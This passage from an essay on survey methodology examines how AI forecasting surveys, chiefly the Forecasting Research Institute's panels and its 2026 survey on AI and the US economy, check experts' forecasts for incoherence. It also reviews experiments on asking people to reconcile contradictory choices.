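The institute also had to drop a question about the use of AI teaching tools in schools because people had interpreted it in opposing ways. Their answers could also have passed every check.

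A question in the eighth wave avoided the confusion between votes and probabilities. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means an affordable AI system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work. The median expert answered 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Respondents then forecast the date assuming this happens, and the median was 2050.

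A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI without mentioning that the date is conditional on that assumption, which makes it easy to misread. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Based on the other percentiles in the summary, their forecast wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The form could have shown people this implied forecast and asked whether they agreed with it.

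### Asking the same people again

The eighth wave was also the first to repeat an earlier question. Panelists had first answered it in the summer of 2025, when they forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040 using the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. People divide 100% among the levels, and the institute reports averages instead of medians because the averages still add up to 100%.

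The institute compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) rightly recommend following a fixed group of people when a panel loses and gains members, because a change in the panel's average may come from a change in who answered. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes a statistical method that instead handles gaps by keeping an estimate for each forecaster who misses a round. In a European Central Bank survey about inflation, this method produced more accurate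 combined forecasts than simple averaging. Neither approach explains why an individual gave a different answer.

The institute's summary doesn't say whether the form showed people their earlier answers. Some of the stability may come from people repeating their old forecast if they could see it, and some of the changes may come from people forgetting how they had used the scale if they couldn't. Even without a reminder on the form, the earlier results may have influenced people, since the institute publishes them and panelists can compare their own forecasts with everyone else's. Showing the old answers to a random half of the panel would separate these effects.

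As in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, a changed forecast isn't in itself a sign of incoherence.

### Coherent and wrong

In the second wave, panelists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that they gave separate probabilities for 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert forecast for 2040 was 60%. A quarter of experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

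Suppose one expert forecast 5%, 15% and 30% for the three dates, and another forecast 70%, 60% and 80%. The first forecast is coherent, but the second isn't, because its probability falls between 2027 and 2030. If AI then helps to solve one of the problems before the first date, the answer is yes for all three, and the first expert's squared-error penalties add up to about 2.12, compared with only 0.29 for the second expert. The published checks might not have stopped the second expert, since they cover the order of percentiles but don't mention the order of probabilities for different dates.

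A single event can't show which expert is the better forecaster, and 30% by 2040 may have been a sensible estimate in 2025. But refusing incoherent answers doesn't select for accurate ones. A coherence check would still have helped the second expert a little. Changing the first two forecasts to 65% would have made them coherent and lowered the penalty to 0.285. The same change would have lowered the penalty even if AI had helped to solve a problem only later, or never.

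## The 2026 survey on AI and the economy: sending contradictions back to experts

In a separate survey on AI and the US economy, the Forecasting Research Institute did send contradictions back to the experts. Karger and colleagues ran the survey from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. They tested each expert's answers against seven rules, emailed those whose answers broke a rule, and invited them to revise. No other AI forecasting survey seems to have described such requests in as much detail.

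The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

### Four forecasts for every outcome

Respondents first read descriptions of three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that would take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots can fix plumbing and wash dishes.

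Respondents then gave the probability that each scenario would be the one a panel of experts in 2030 most often chose as the best match for the world. This wording avoids the confusion in LEAP's first wave, where people had to forecast vote shares. On average, the economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

The main part of the survey covered 15 economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They included annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces), the share of national wealth owned by the richest 10%, and the labor force participation rate (the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one). For each outcome and year, respondents gave four medians, one for each scenario and one unconditional, for a total of 120 per person. They were also asked for 10th and 90th percentiles for five of the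 outcomes and for forecasts about government policies.

Karger and colleagues chose this structure to find out whether experts disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what improved AI would do to the economy. It also exposes contradictions like the one in the first section, where Nora's growth forecasts had the same structure. Her scenario answers implied an unconditional forecast of 2.65%, but she had entered 5%.

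### The seven flags

The team calls its seven checks "flags", and all of them use only the medians. In the table, S, M and R are a person's forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress, U is the unconditional forecast, and a, b and c are the probabilities of the three scenarios.

| Flag | What triggers it | Would it always be a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U differs from aS + bM + cR by more than 5 times the size of U | No, because the formula is exact only for means |
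| 2 | U is below the lowest or above the highest of S, M and R | Yes |
| 3 | M is not between S and R | No |
| 4 | R − S has the opposite sign from that of more than 85% of participants | No |
| 5 | R − S is positive for one year and negative for the other | No |
| 6 | A forecast is outside limits that the team chose for that outcome | No |
| 7 | Within one scenario, unemployment and the shares of workers in white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs add up to more than 100% | No, because the sum is exact only for means |

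(The paper describes flags 4 and 5 in words, and R − S is the simplest way to write them as formulas.) The team also checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the flags are not strict rules of logic and that reasonable forecasts may trigger them. One of their aims was to make sure that unusual forecasts were intentional and not typing errors.

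### Why flag 2 is a rule of logic

An unconditional median can't be higher than all of the scenario medians or lower than all of them. To see why, take the highest of the three scenario medians and call it H. In every scenario, the forecaster gives at least a 50% chance that growth will be H or less, because no scenario has a median above H. Her overall probability is the average of the three, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is:

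P(growth ≤ H) = a × P(growth ≤ H if slow) + b × P(growth ≤ H if moderate) + c × P(growth ≤ H if rapid)

Each of the three probabilities on the right is at least 50%, and a, b and c add up to 1, so the total is also at least 50%. Her unconditional median therefore can't be above H. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that it can't be below the lowest scenario median. (Strictly, there is one exception. If the total is exactly 50% and she rules out every value between H and some higher number, that higher number also counts as a median. Hardly anyone would hold such a view about economic growth.)

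Nora's scenario medians were 2%, 2.5% and 4%, so her 5% triggers flag 2, regardless of the probabilities she gave the scenarios or how uncertain she is within each.

The proof assumes that one of the scenarios must happen. The survey defined them to cover every case, but a respondent might not have read them that way. One AI policy expert explained that their unconditional forecast reflected the risk of AI "falling short of expectations" and investors pulling back. The slow scenario describes AI as a capable assistant, so a respondent could easily picture a fairly healthy economy under it and account for a crash only in the unconditional forecast. That forecast might then break the rule by falling below all three scenario medians. The cause would be a misunderstanding of what the slow scenario includes, and the respondent's view about the crash would still be worth keeping.

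Flag 2 also has no tolerance for small differences, which makes it strictest for people who expect AI to matter little. If someone enters the same number for all three scenarios, their unconditional forecast has to match it exactly. The median superforecaster expected average life satisfaction in 2050 to be 7.0 out of 10 whatever happens with AI. Anyone who entered 7.0 three times and then 6.9 would trigger the flag, while someone with scenario forecasts from 2% to 20% could be inconsistent by several points without triggering it.

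### Why flag 1 rarely triggers

Flag 1 compares the unconditional forecast with the implied one, aS + bM + cR. Karger and colleagues say this formula holds "under mild assumptions". It always holds for means, but medians can differ a lot from its result when one scenario is extreme.

Suppose an economist gives the three scenarios probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, and is sure that growth in them would be 2%, 2.5% and 20%, respectively. Her median is 2.5%, because she gives a 40% chance to growth of 2% and an 85% chance to growth of 2.5% or less. The formula gives her mean, which is 0.4 × 2 + 0.45 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.925%. Both numbers are correct, but a strict version of flag 1 would treat the 2.4-point gap between them as a mistake.

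Some tolerance is therefore necessary, but the published threshold is very loose. Nora's unconditional forecast is 5% and her implied forecast is 2.65%, a gap of 2.35 points. Only a gap of more than 5 × 5 = 25 points would trigger Flag 1, so her implied forecast would have to be above 30% or below −20%. For someone with an unconditional forecast of 2.5%, close to what most respondents gave, the implied forecast would have to be above 15% or below −10%.

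For labor force participation, the flag is practically useless. An unconditional forecast of 60% would trigger it only if the implied forecast were above 360%, which is impossible for a share of the population. The same is true of seven of the 15 outcomes, because if all four forecasts are within the limits of flag 6, they can't trigger flag 1. The threshold is strict only near zero. An economist whose unconditional forecast is zero growth would trigger the flag with an implied forecast of 0.1%.

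The 5 may be a misprint. Nora would still barely pass with a factor of 0.5, but she would fail with 0.05. However, a factor of 0.05 would also flag the economist in the example above, who had done nothing wrong.

### Good reasons to trigger the other flags

Some of the written explanations show how a thoughtful expert could break the remaining rules. One economist worried that under rapid progress, AI might advance faster than governments could control it and destroy much of civilization, "reducing GDP growth to 0". Someone who thought this more likely than not could forecast higher growth for moderate progress than for slow progress, but much lower growth for rapid progress, which would trigger flag 3. If most other people expected rapid progress to raise growth, the forecast would also trigger flag 4.

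Flag 5 assumes that AI's effect has the same direction in 2030 and 2050. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part in the survey, quotes an economist who expected AI to boost growth mostly while businesses are adopting it. If adoption finishes by 2045, growth from 2045 to 2050 could be lower than if adoption were still under way. On this view, by speeding up adoption, rapid progress might well raise growth in the years before 2030 and reduce it in the years before 2050.

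The shares in Flag 7 can't add up to more than 100%, since nobody can be both unemployed and in a white-collar job, but their medians can. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, and in each one a different pair of sectors employs half the workforce each while the third sector employs nobody. Every sector then has a median of 50%, and the three medians add up to 150%. Real forecasts are rarely this odd, so a total above 100% is still a good sign of a mistake. The flag also misses many mistakes. In early 2025, the four shares added up to about 83%, and most of the other 17% were public sector and agricultural workers. A respondent who forgot to account for government workers could enter shares adding up to 99% and pass.

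### What the emails said

After collecting the answers, the team identified everyone who had triggered at least one flag and emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters among them. Each email described the relevant check and listed the answers that had triggered it. The team encouraged people to revise answers if they had misread a question or made a typing error, but told them explicitly that they didn't have to change anything that reflected their true beliefs. People who reported spending substantial time on the review could receive an extra $50.

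The team did not contact members of the public, although their forecasts had several of the same problems.

After the revisions, the team removed forecasts only when a person had not repaired a flag 2 violation. It then dropped all of that person's forecasts for that outcome and year, including the scenario forecasts and the other percentiles. This is harsh on someone who got only the unconditional number wrong, but the team could not tell which number was wrong. Forecasts for other outcomes stayed in, and so did answers that triggered any of the other six flags.

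The rule for flag 2 doesn't quite fit the promise in the email. If Nora replied that 5% is what she really believes, the team would still leave out her growth forecasts. Revision was voluntary, but people with flag 2 had to revise to stay in the results, and Karger and colleagues don't mention telling them this. Telling them would have been fairer and might have led more people to respond, but it could also have tempted some to type in any number within the range.

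### What changed

The group forecasts changed little. The table gives median forecasts for annual GDP growth, in percent, before and after the whole process of emails, revisions and removals:

| Group | Usable respondents | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 → 64 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 3.5 → 3.3 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 3.5 → 3.5 |
| AI experts | 52 → 47 | 2.6 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 3.7 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 5.4 → 5.3 |
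| Superforecasters | 38 → 35 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 3.9 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 4.5 → 4.0 |
| Public (no emails) | 401 → 261 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 3.8 → 3.5 | 3.0 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 4.5 |

These are the corresponding figures for the labor force participation rate:

| Group | Usable respondents | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 → 60 | 61.0 → 61.0 | 59.3 → 59.1 | 58.8 → 58.3 | 55.5 → 55.0 |
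| AI experts | 52 → 47 | 61.4 → 61.1 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 55.0 → 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 38 → 34 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 59.0 → 58.2 | 53.5 → 54.6 |
| Public (no emails) | 401 → 226 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 60.0 → 60.6 | 60.5 → 60.0 | 57.0 → 57.7 |

The growth forecasts changed only downward, by at most half a percentage point. Karger and colleagues say that the participation forecasts tended to become slightly more extreme. That is true of the economists and AI experts, but the superforecasters' forecast for 2050 under rapid progress became less extreme, rising from 53.5% to 54.6%. These changes are small compared with the experts' uncertainty. For growth in 2030 under rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10th percentile of 1.2% and a 90th percentile of 5.5%.

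The tables combine revisions with removals, so they don't isolate the effect of asking experts to reconsider. The public's forecasts changed by about as much as the experts', and those changes came entirely from removals because nobody had asked the public to revise. Removals could also explain the experts' changes. Dropping five of 69 economists might be enough to lower a median from 3.5% to 3.3%.

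Karger and colleagues don't report how many experts triggered a flag, how many answered the email or how many revised. These would be the most useful numbers for anyone planning a similar survey. They report only how many people still had a flag 2 violation at the end. For GDP growth, 13 of the 159 experts and superforecasters (8%) did, compared with 140 of the 401 members of the public (35%). For total factor productivity, a measure of how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital, the public sample shrank from 401 to 210.

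The emails may explain some of the difference between 8% and 35%. But the experts also knew more about the subject and earned at least $500, while members of the public received $30 or $40. Superforecasters have years of practice with probabilities. The team could not measure the effect of the emails because it had no group of experts who triggered flags but received no email. It could have created one at no cost by emailing a random half of the experts first and counting the remaining violations in both halves before emailing the rest.

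After the process, the economists' group forecasts for growth were nearly consistent. Weighting their median forecasts for 2030 by their average scenario probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.47%, close to their unconditional forecast of 2.5%. The AI experts' forecasts for 2050 were less consistent. The same calculation gives about 3.7%, but their unconditional median was 3.0%. Because these are group medians, the gap doesn't show that any individual AI expert was incoherent.

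### Questioning only unusual answers

Flags 4 and 6 could introduce bias because they apply only to answers that most people would find surprising. As in the earlier example of the two mistyped growth forecasts, the team catches errors that make a forecast look radical and misses those that make it look ordinary, even if nobody feels pressure to conform.

Pressure to conform could add to the effect. Flag 4 depends on what other participants answered, so an email that described it accurately would tell a dissenter that more than 85% of the others disagreed. Some dissenters would reconsider, which may be sensible, since the majority could be right. Some might change their answers to avoid standing out. Either way, the final forecasts would be less independent than the original ones and would show more agreement.

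How much this matters depends partly on the limits for flag 6. The team meant them to be lenient, and for some outcomes they are. For others, they are close to what many experts expect:

| Outcome | Recent value | Limits | Economists' median for 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | −2% to 30% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 25% to 85% | 55% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 50% to 90% | 80% |
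| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% | 1% to 80% | 62% |
| Share of US electricity used by AI | 1% | 1% to 50% | 15% |

For each outcome, the survey used the same lower and upper limits for 2030 and 2050. An 80% limit on AI-assisted work hours makes sense for 2030, but by 2050, under rapid progress, AI could be part of nearly all work. The median economist already expected 62%, so a forecast of 85% doesn't suggest a typing error. The lower limit for electricity equaled the team's own estimate for 2024, so a forecast of even a slight decline would trigger the flag.

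We know of at least one participant whose considered view was outside the limits. Bayesian Investor no longer has his answers to this survey, but he answered equivalent questions for LEAP in February 2026. He gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast that the US economy would grow 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%. He says his forecast for 2045 to 2050, the period in the economic survey, should have been higher still. He expects AI and robots to replace most human labor in the 2030s, after which growth would depend on how fast people and machines can build more robots.

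If he gave a similar answer in the economic survey, it triggered flag 6, though he doesn't mention receiving an email about it. His forecast may prove far too high, but he meant it, so an email could only have taken up his time or moved him closer to the other superforecasters, whose median was 2.5%. He also thinks that many of the survey's forecasts are probably too cautious by a factor of about ten. If he is right, a process that flags high growth forecasts and accepts low ones would flag the wrong people.

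The design has some protection against this. The team told people in the emails to keep any answer they believed, and didn't remove anyone for triggering flag 4 or 6. Bayesian Investor could have ignored the email and stayed in the results. Unusual views also remained in the results. Karger and colleagues mention that some experts forecast growth well above 10%, the point at which the team capped its charts and variance calculations.

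They also point out that the group forecasts hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because medians barely respond to changes in extreme forecasts. If Bayesian Investor had lowered his forecast from 32% to 10%, the superforecasters' median would not have changed. A better test would be to compare the highest forecasts, or the number of people who expected growth above 10%, before and after the emails, but the paper doesn't report either.

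The closest available comparison is LEAP, whose panelists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The number of LEAP respondents is nearly the same for every outcome, so the team apparently didn't remove anyone for incoherence. A quarter of LEAP's AI experts forecast growth above 11.1% for 2050 under rapid progress, while a quarter of those in the economic survey forecast growth above 10.0%. For economists, the cutoffs were 5.6% and 4.5%. The emails may have led some experts to lower very high forecasts. But the public, who received no emails, showed a similar gap, with cutoffs of 7.8% and 7.0%. The two surveys also had different participants and ran at somewhat different times.

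A survey could avoid the one-sided correction by asking everyone to review a few answers, some flagged and some picked at random. Someone who had typed 3% instead of 30% would have a chance to notice. People with unusual views would get the same kind of message as everyone else, and the random answers would show how often people revise when nothing is wrong. The drawback is that everyone would have more work.

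Like the emails, the survey form may have pushed respondents toward conventional forecasts. It showed historical data next to most questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored too strongly on these data. The page about the scenarios showed LEAP's earlier results, including an average forecast that 22% of panelists would choose rapid progress. Every respondent saw these numbers before answering, so they could have influenced many more forecasts than an email to a few dissenters.

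### What the flags miss

Suppose a respondent assigns probabilities of 45%, 50% and 5% to slow, moderate and rapid progress, forecasts growth of 2%, 3% and 20% in those scenarios, and then gives an unconditional forecast of 15%. None of the flags would catch this, because 15% is between 2% and 20%, the scenarios are in order, and flag 1 requires a gap of 75 points. But her forecasts would be coherent only if she thought growth had at least a 47% chance of reaching 15% without rapid progress. She has almost certainly made a mistake, and a message showing her implied forecast of 3.4% would have been more helpful than many of the messages the team sent.

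The flags also don't use the 10th and 90th percentiles, so they can miss contradictions. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 30% chance and forecast median growth of 5% if it happens. That implies at least a 15% chance of growth of 5% or more, because half of 30% is 15%. But if his unconditional 90th percentile is 3%, he gives at most a 10% chance to anything higher. His four medians might be 2%, 2.5%, 5% and 2.5%, which pass every check.

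Contradictions of this kind were common even after the revisions. The team found them when it tried to separate the sources of disagreement among forecasters. It fitted one smooth distribution to each person's unconditional forecast and another to their forecast for rapid progress, then calculated what these implied for slow and moderate progress combined. For some people, the implied variance was negative, which is impossible. Given the probability they assigned to rapid progress, their forecast for it was too different or too uncertain to be consistent with their unconditional forecast.

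According to the paper's text, this happened for 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the outcome and year, but the detailed table gives about 6% to 16%. For the public, the table gives 22% to 42%. Some of these failures may have come from the choice of distribution rather than from respondents' mistakes. But the team found them during the analysis and dropped the forecasts without going back to the respondents. Checking the percentiles during the survey could have caught the clearest cases, such as the economist whose 90th percentile was 3%.

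A mistake in the survey created another consistency check. Each person ranked ten groups of occupations by how much employment would grow or shrink by 2030, but two of the ten versions of this question listed the same occupation twice. The team counted one copy if a respondent put both on the same side of zero, and neither copy otherwise. The paper doesn't report how respondents placed the two copies, which would show how reliably people answer the same question within a single list.

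### Eight hours at $100 an hour

The survey took eight hours on average, about 30 times as long as the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Economists and AI experts were paid $100 an hour for their self-reported time, with a minimum of five hours and a maximum of ten. Superforecasters were paid $60 an hour with the same limits. The team also promised prizes for the most insightful written explanations, including ten of $500 for the experts. Unlike LEAP, the survey offered no prizes for accuracy, so respondents had no financial reason to make their numbers coherent.

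Reconciliation was cheap compared with this. Paying the 147 economists and AI experts who completed the survey for eight hours each would have cost about $118,000. If all of them and all 38 superforecasters had claimed the extra $50, the reviews would have added $9,250. The team would also have spent time writing the emails and processing the replies, but most of the checking is simple arithmetic a computer can do.

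Those 147 people were only 3% of the 4,866 experts the team had contacted, a smaller share than either LEAP or AI Impacts had recruited. Among superforecasters, whom the institute knew from earlier projects, 38 out of 54 took part. The reconciliation requests can't have caused much of the low response among experts, because people received them only after finishing the survey. The survey took a full working day, which would put off most people even at $100 an hour. The team then excluded 26 of the 147 for not meeting its criteria for the expert groups, which left 121.

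The economists who took part were unrepresentative of those invited. Of the participants, 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those on the team's lists, and 35% worked in North America, compared with 55%. Two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Bayesian Investor suspects a similar problem among AI company employees, since those who expect the biggest changes from AI may be the least willing to take a day off from building it. Of the roughly 2,200 employees on the original lists, 30 took part.

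The team weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and location. This lowered their forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%, and their growth forecast for the same scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%. The coherence process had changed the participation forecast by half a percentage point and left the growth forecast unchanged. The headline results therefore depended more on which economists had agreed to spend eight hours on the survey than on whether their answers were consistent.

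## Experiments that show people their own contradictions

Experts who are asked to reconcile inconsistent forecasts may change an answer because they notice a slip or a misreading, and the new answer is then closer to what they believe. But they may also make the numbers consistent just to satisfy the questioner, which hides uncertainty that was visible in the original answers.

No AI survey has isolated the effect of such a request, because the 2026 economic survey had no comparison group. But economists and psychologists have run controlled experiments on choices between gambles, and survey researchers have tested on-screen prompts in web surveys.

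### A rule that people may not accept

The oldest of these experiments use a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the four gambles pay as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
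| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 because it makes them rich for certain. The same people often choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But tickets 12 to 100 give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair, because they pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4. On the other 11 tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Choosing Gambles 1 and 4 therefore breaks the "sure-thing principle", which says that an outcome two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them.

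The statistician Leonard Savage had made this principle part of his theory of rational choice, but he broke it when Allais showed him the problem. He later reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had corrected an error.

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. *Savage's Response to Allais as Broomean Reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2021) reports that 29 people made the choices without real money at stake, and 59% broke the principle. Those who broke it then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional "Dr. S", while the rest read an argument for breaking it, attributed to "Dr. A". Everyone could then reconsider. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr. A was slightly more persuasive than Dr. S.

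Arguing against both kinds of answer is a useful control. If Savage's argument corrects mistakes, it should change more minds than the opposing argument, and here it didn't. But with about 17 people in one group and 12 in the other, the experiment could have detected only a huge difference.

In a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, but most of them chose in line with the principle in the Allais problem. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports this result in a review of such experiments.

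Dietrich and colleagues also question whether Savage corrected an error at all. He knew every prize and probability both times he chose, but he looked at the problem differently. A list of percentages draws attention to 10% versus 11%, while a table of tickets draws attention to the one ticket that could leave him with nothing. Savage trusted the choice he made with the table, but another person might trust the choice they made with the list.

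The same could happen with AI timelines. Suppose Nora learns that she gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043 in one question format and 30% in the other. She may keep the number from the format that feels more natural to her. Her answers would then agree, but we still wouldn't know whether she had held that view all along.

### Letting people drop the rule instead

Letting people reject the rule as well as change their answers makes it easier to tell whether they agree with it or are only obeying it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave this option to 110 people, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University.

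Participants first looked at six rules of rational choice, shown as simple diagrams. One was transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them, with real money at stake, or to make that choice themselves. On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, and many broke rules they had selected. People who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts who know and accept the laws of probability may likewise break them without noticing.

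Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with a neutral explanation of which choice followed from the rule. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same when a question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you rejected changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
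| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a part that two lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing a third lottery into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules together | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposites of these rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

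(The remaining participants did both, or made changes that still broke the rule.)

People revised most when the conflict was easy to see, such as when they had given two different answers to the same question. They revised least when they had broken the last of the six rules, although they had selected that rule most often and it is hard to think of a good reason to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't say whether these people disagreed with the rule in that case or didn't understand how it applied. A survey team faces the same ambiguity when an expert keeps a contradictory forecast. Nora would see the mistake in her laundry percentiles at once, but she might leave her growth forecasts alone because she didn't follow the point about weighted averages.

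The bottom row of the table is the control for participants revising their choices merely because someone asks. Participants could also select the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 10% did, but when their choices conflicted with such a rule, they changed the choices to obey it 20% of the time.

People who select an absurd rule are probably more confused than most, which makes this an imperfect baseline. A fairer comparison uses only people who had selected both a rule and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 40% of conflicts and to fit the absurd one in 19%. People therefore distinguished between the rules, but still made a fair number of revisions without a good reason.

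In an online version with 500 participants, this difference disappeared. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the rule about mixing in a third lottery, which is probably the hardest to understand. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the rule and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite. They also dropped the two rules at nearly the same rate (24% and 22%), so their revisions are not evidence that they recognized a mistake.

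Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the rule 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). This is only a correlation, but it fits the suspicion that some people defer to a rule when they are unsure. One participant reported finding the choices that broke the rule the hardest and letting the rule decide all of them in the end.

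### Questioning consistent answers too

Benjamin and colleagues, who used a different control, asked 596 Cornell students to make 37 hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Many of these were the same choice in different forms. A student might see an investment first as a two-stage gamble and later as a list of final outcomes with their probabilities.

The computer then showed students pairs of their choices that conflicted, with a question about whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices or the choices should be the same. Students could change either choice, switch both or leave them alone. The same question appeared with a random quarter of the pairs that already agreed. In the first round of questions, students saw about ten pairs of each kind.

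The main results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised conflicting choices toward consistency 46% of the time, but changed consistent ones 1.9% of the time.

People clearly don't revise at random when a survey lets them change their answers. But this control can't rule out that the students wanted to look consistent. A student who wants to please the researchers will change conflicting pairs and leave matching pairs alone, just like a student who is honestly correcting mistakes. The students also read in the question that their choices might need to be the same.

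The second session provides a better test, because students who were only tidying their choices might settle on a different set each time. Their initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time, and their revised choices matched 72.2% of the time. The revisions therefore seem to have brought students slightly closer to a stable view, although more than a quarter of the revised choices still differed between sessions.

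Another sign that students revised honestly is that they kept breaking one rule as often as before. Across all the rules, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. The exception was the rule that a choice shouldn't depend on a safe option the person had turned down earlier, which students broke 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. If they had only been trying to please the researchers, they would probably have fixed these conflicts too.

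Students also gave reasons for their revisions. In 46% of cases they said they had initially made a mistake, and in 38% they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Only 1% said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, although people may not admit this or be aware of it.

The students in the 38% seem to have formed a new opinion during the session, which doesn't fit either view of reconciliation. They hadn't made a mistake, and they didn't report trying to please anyone. An expert might also form a new opinion about an AI forecast this way, perhaps for good reasons. But a survey meant to measure what the field thinks would then report the views of people who had done an exercise that most of their colleagues hadn't.

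Some conflicts seem to reflect real uncertainty. Students sometimes made circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The computer then prompted them to rank the options, and they refused in 160 of 591 cases. The most common reason, given in 46% of the refusals, was that they didn't know what they preferred. A hard check would have forced these students to produce a ranking that looked the same as one from someone with a firm view.

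The benefit also partly wore off. The median student had six conflicts at the start of the first session and two at the end. Some conflicts had returned by the start of the second session, though fewer than at first, and the median then fell to one. A panel that surveys the same experts repeatedly shouldn't expect one round of corrections to last.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate, using a statistical model, that random error in the students' choices fell by about 70% between the start and the end, while their average attitude to risk didn't clearly change. In the economic survey, the group medians also hardly moved after the emails. Individual forecasts can become much less noisy without visibly changing the group's median or average, because errors in opposite directions were already canceling out.

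Simply inviting people to reconsider their answers can also make them more consistent. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman, in which people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of their answers, without having any rule explained to them. Their average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on an index where 1 means full consistency with the standard theory of choice. When people are asked to reconcile contradictory answers, some of the improvement may therefore come from taking a second look rather than from learning about the contradiction.

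### Prompts in web surveys

A web survey can give people feedback while they are still answering. In *Reducing Speeding in Web Surveys by Providing Immediate Feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) tested messages that appeared when people answered too quickly. The messages reduced rushing, and in one experiment they also made people less likely to give the same answer to every item in a later list. They did not noticeably increase the number of people who quit the survey partway through.

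The prompts also made one group of respondents more accurate on simple arithmetic questions. *Web Surveys*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, identifies this group as people with some college education or a two-year degree. Arithmetic questions have right answers, so this is direct evidence that a prompt can improve answers and not just change them. But the benefit may not extend to AI researchers, who are presumably better at arithmetic and may make mistakes for other reasons.

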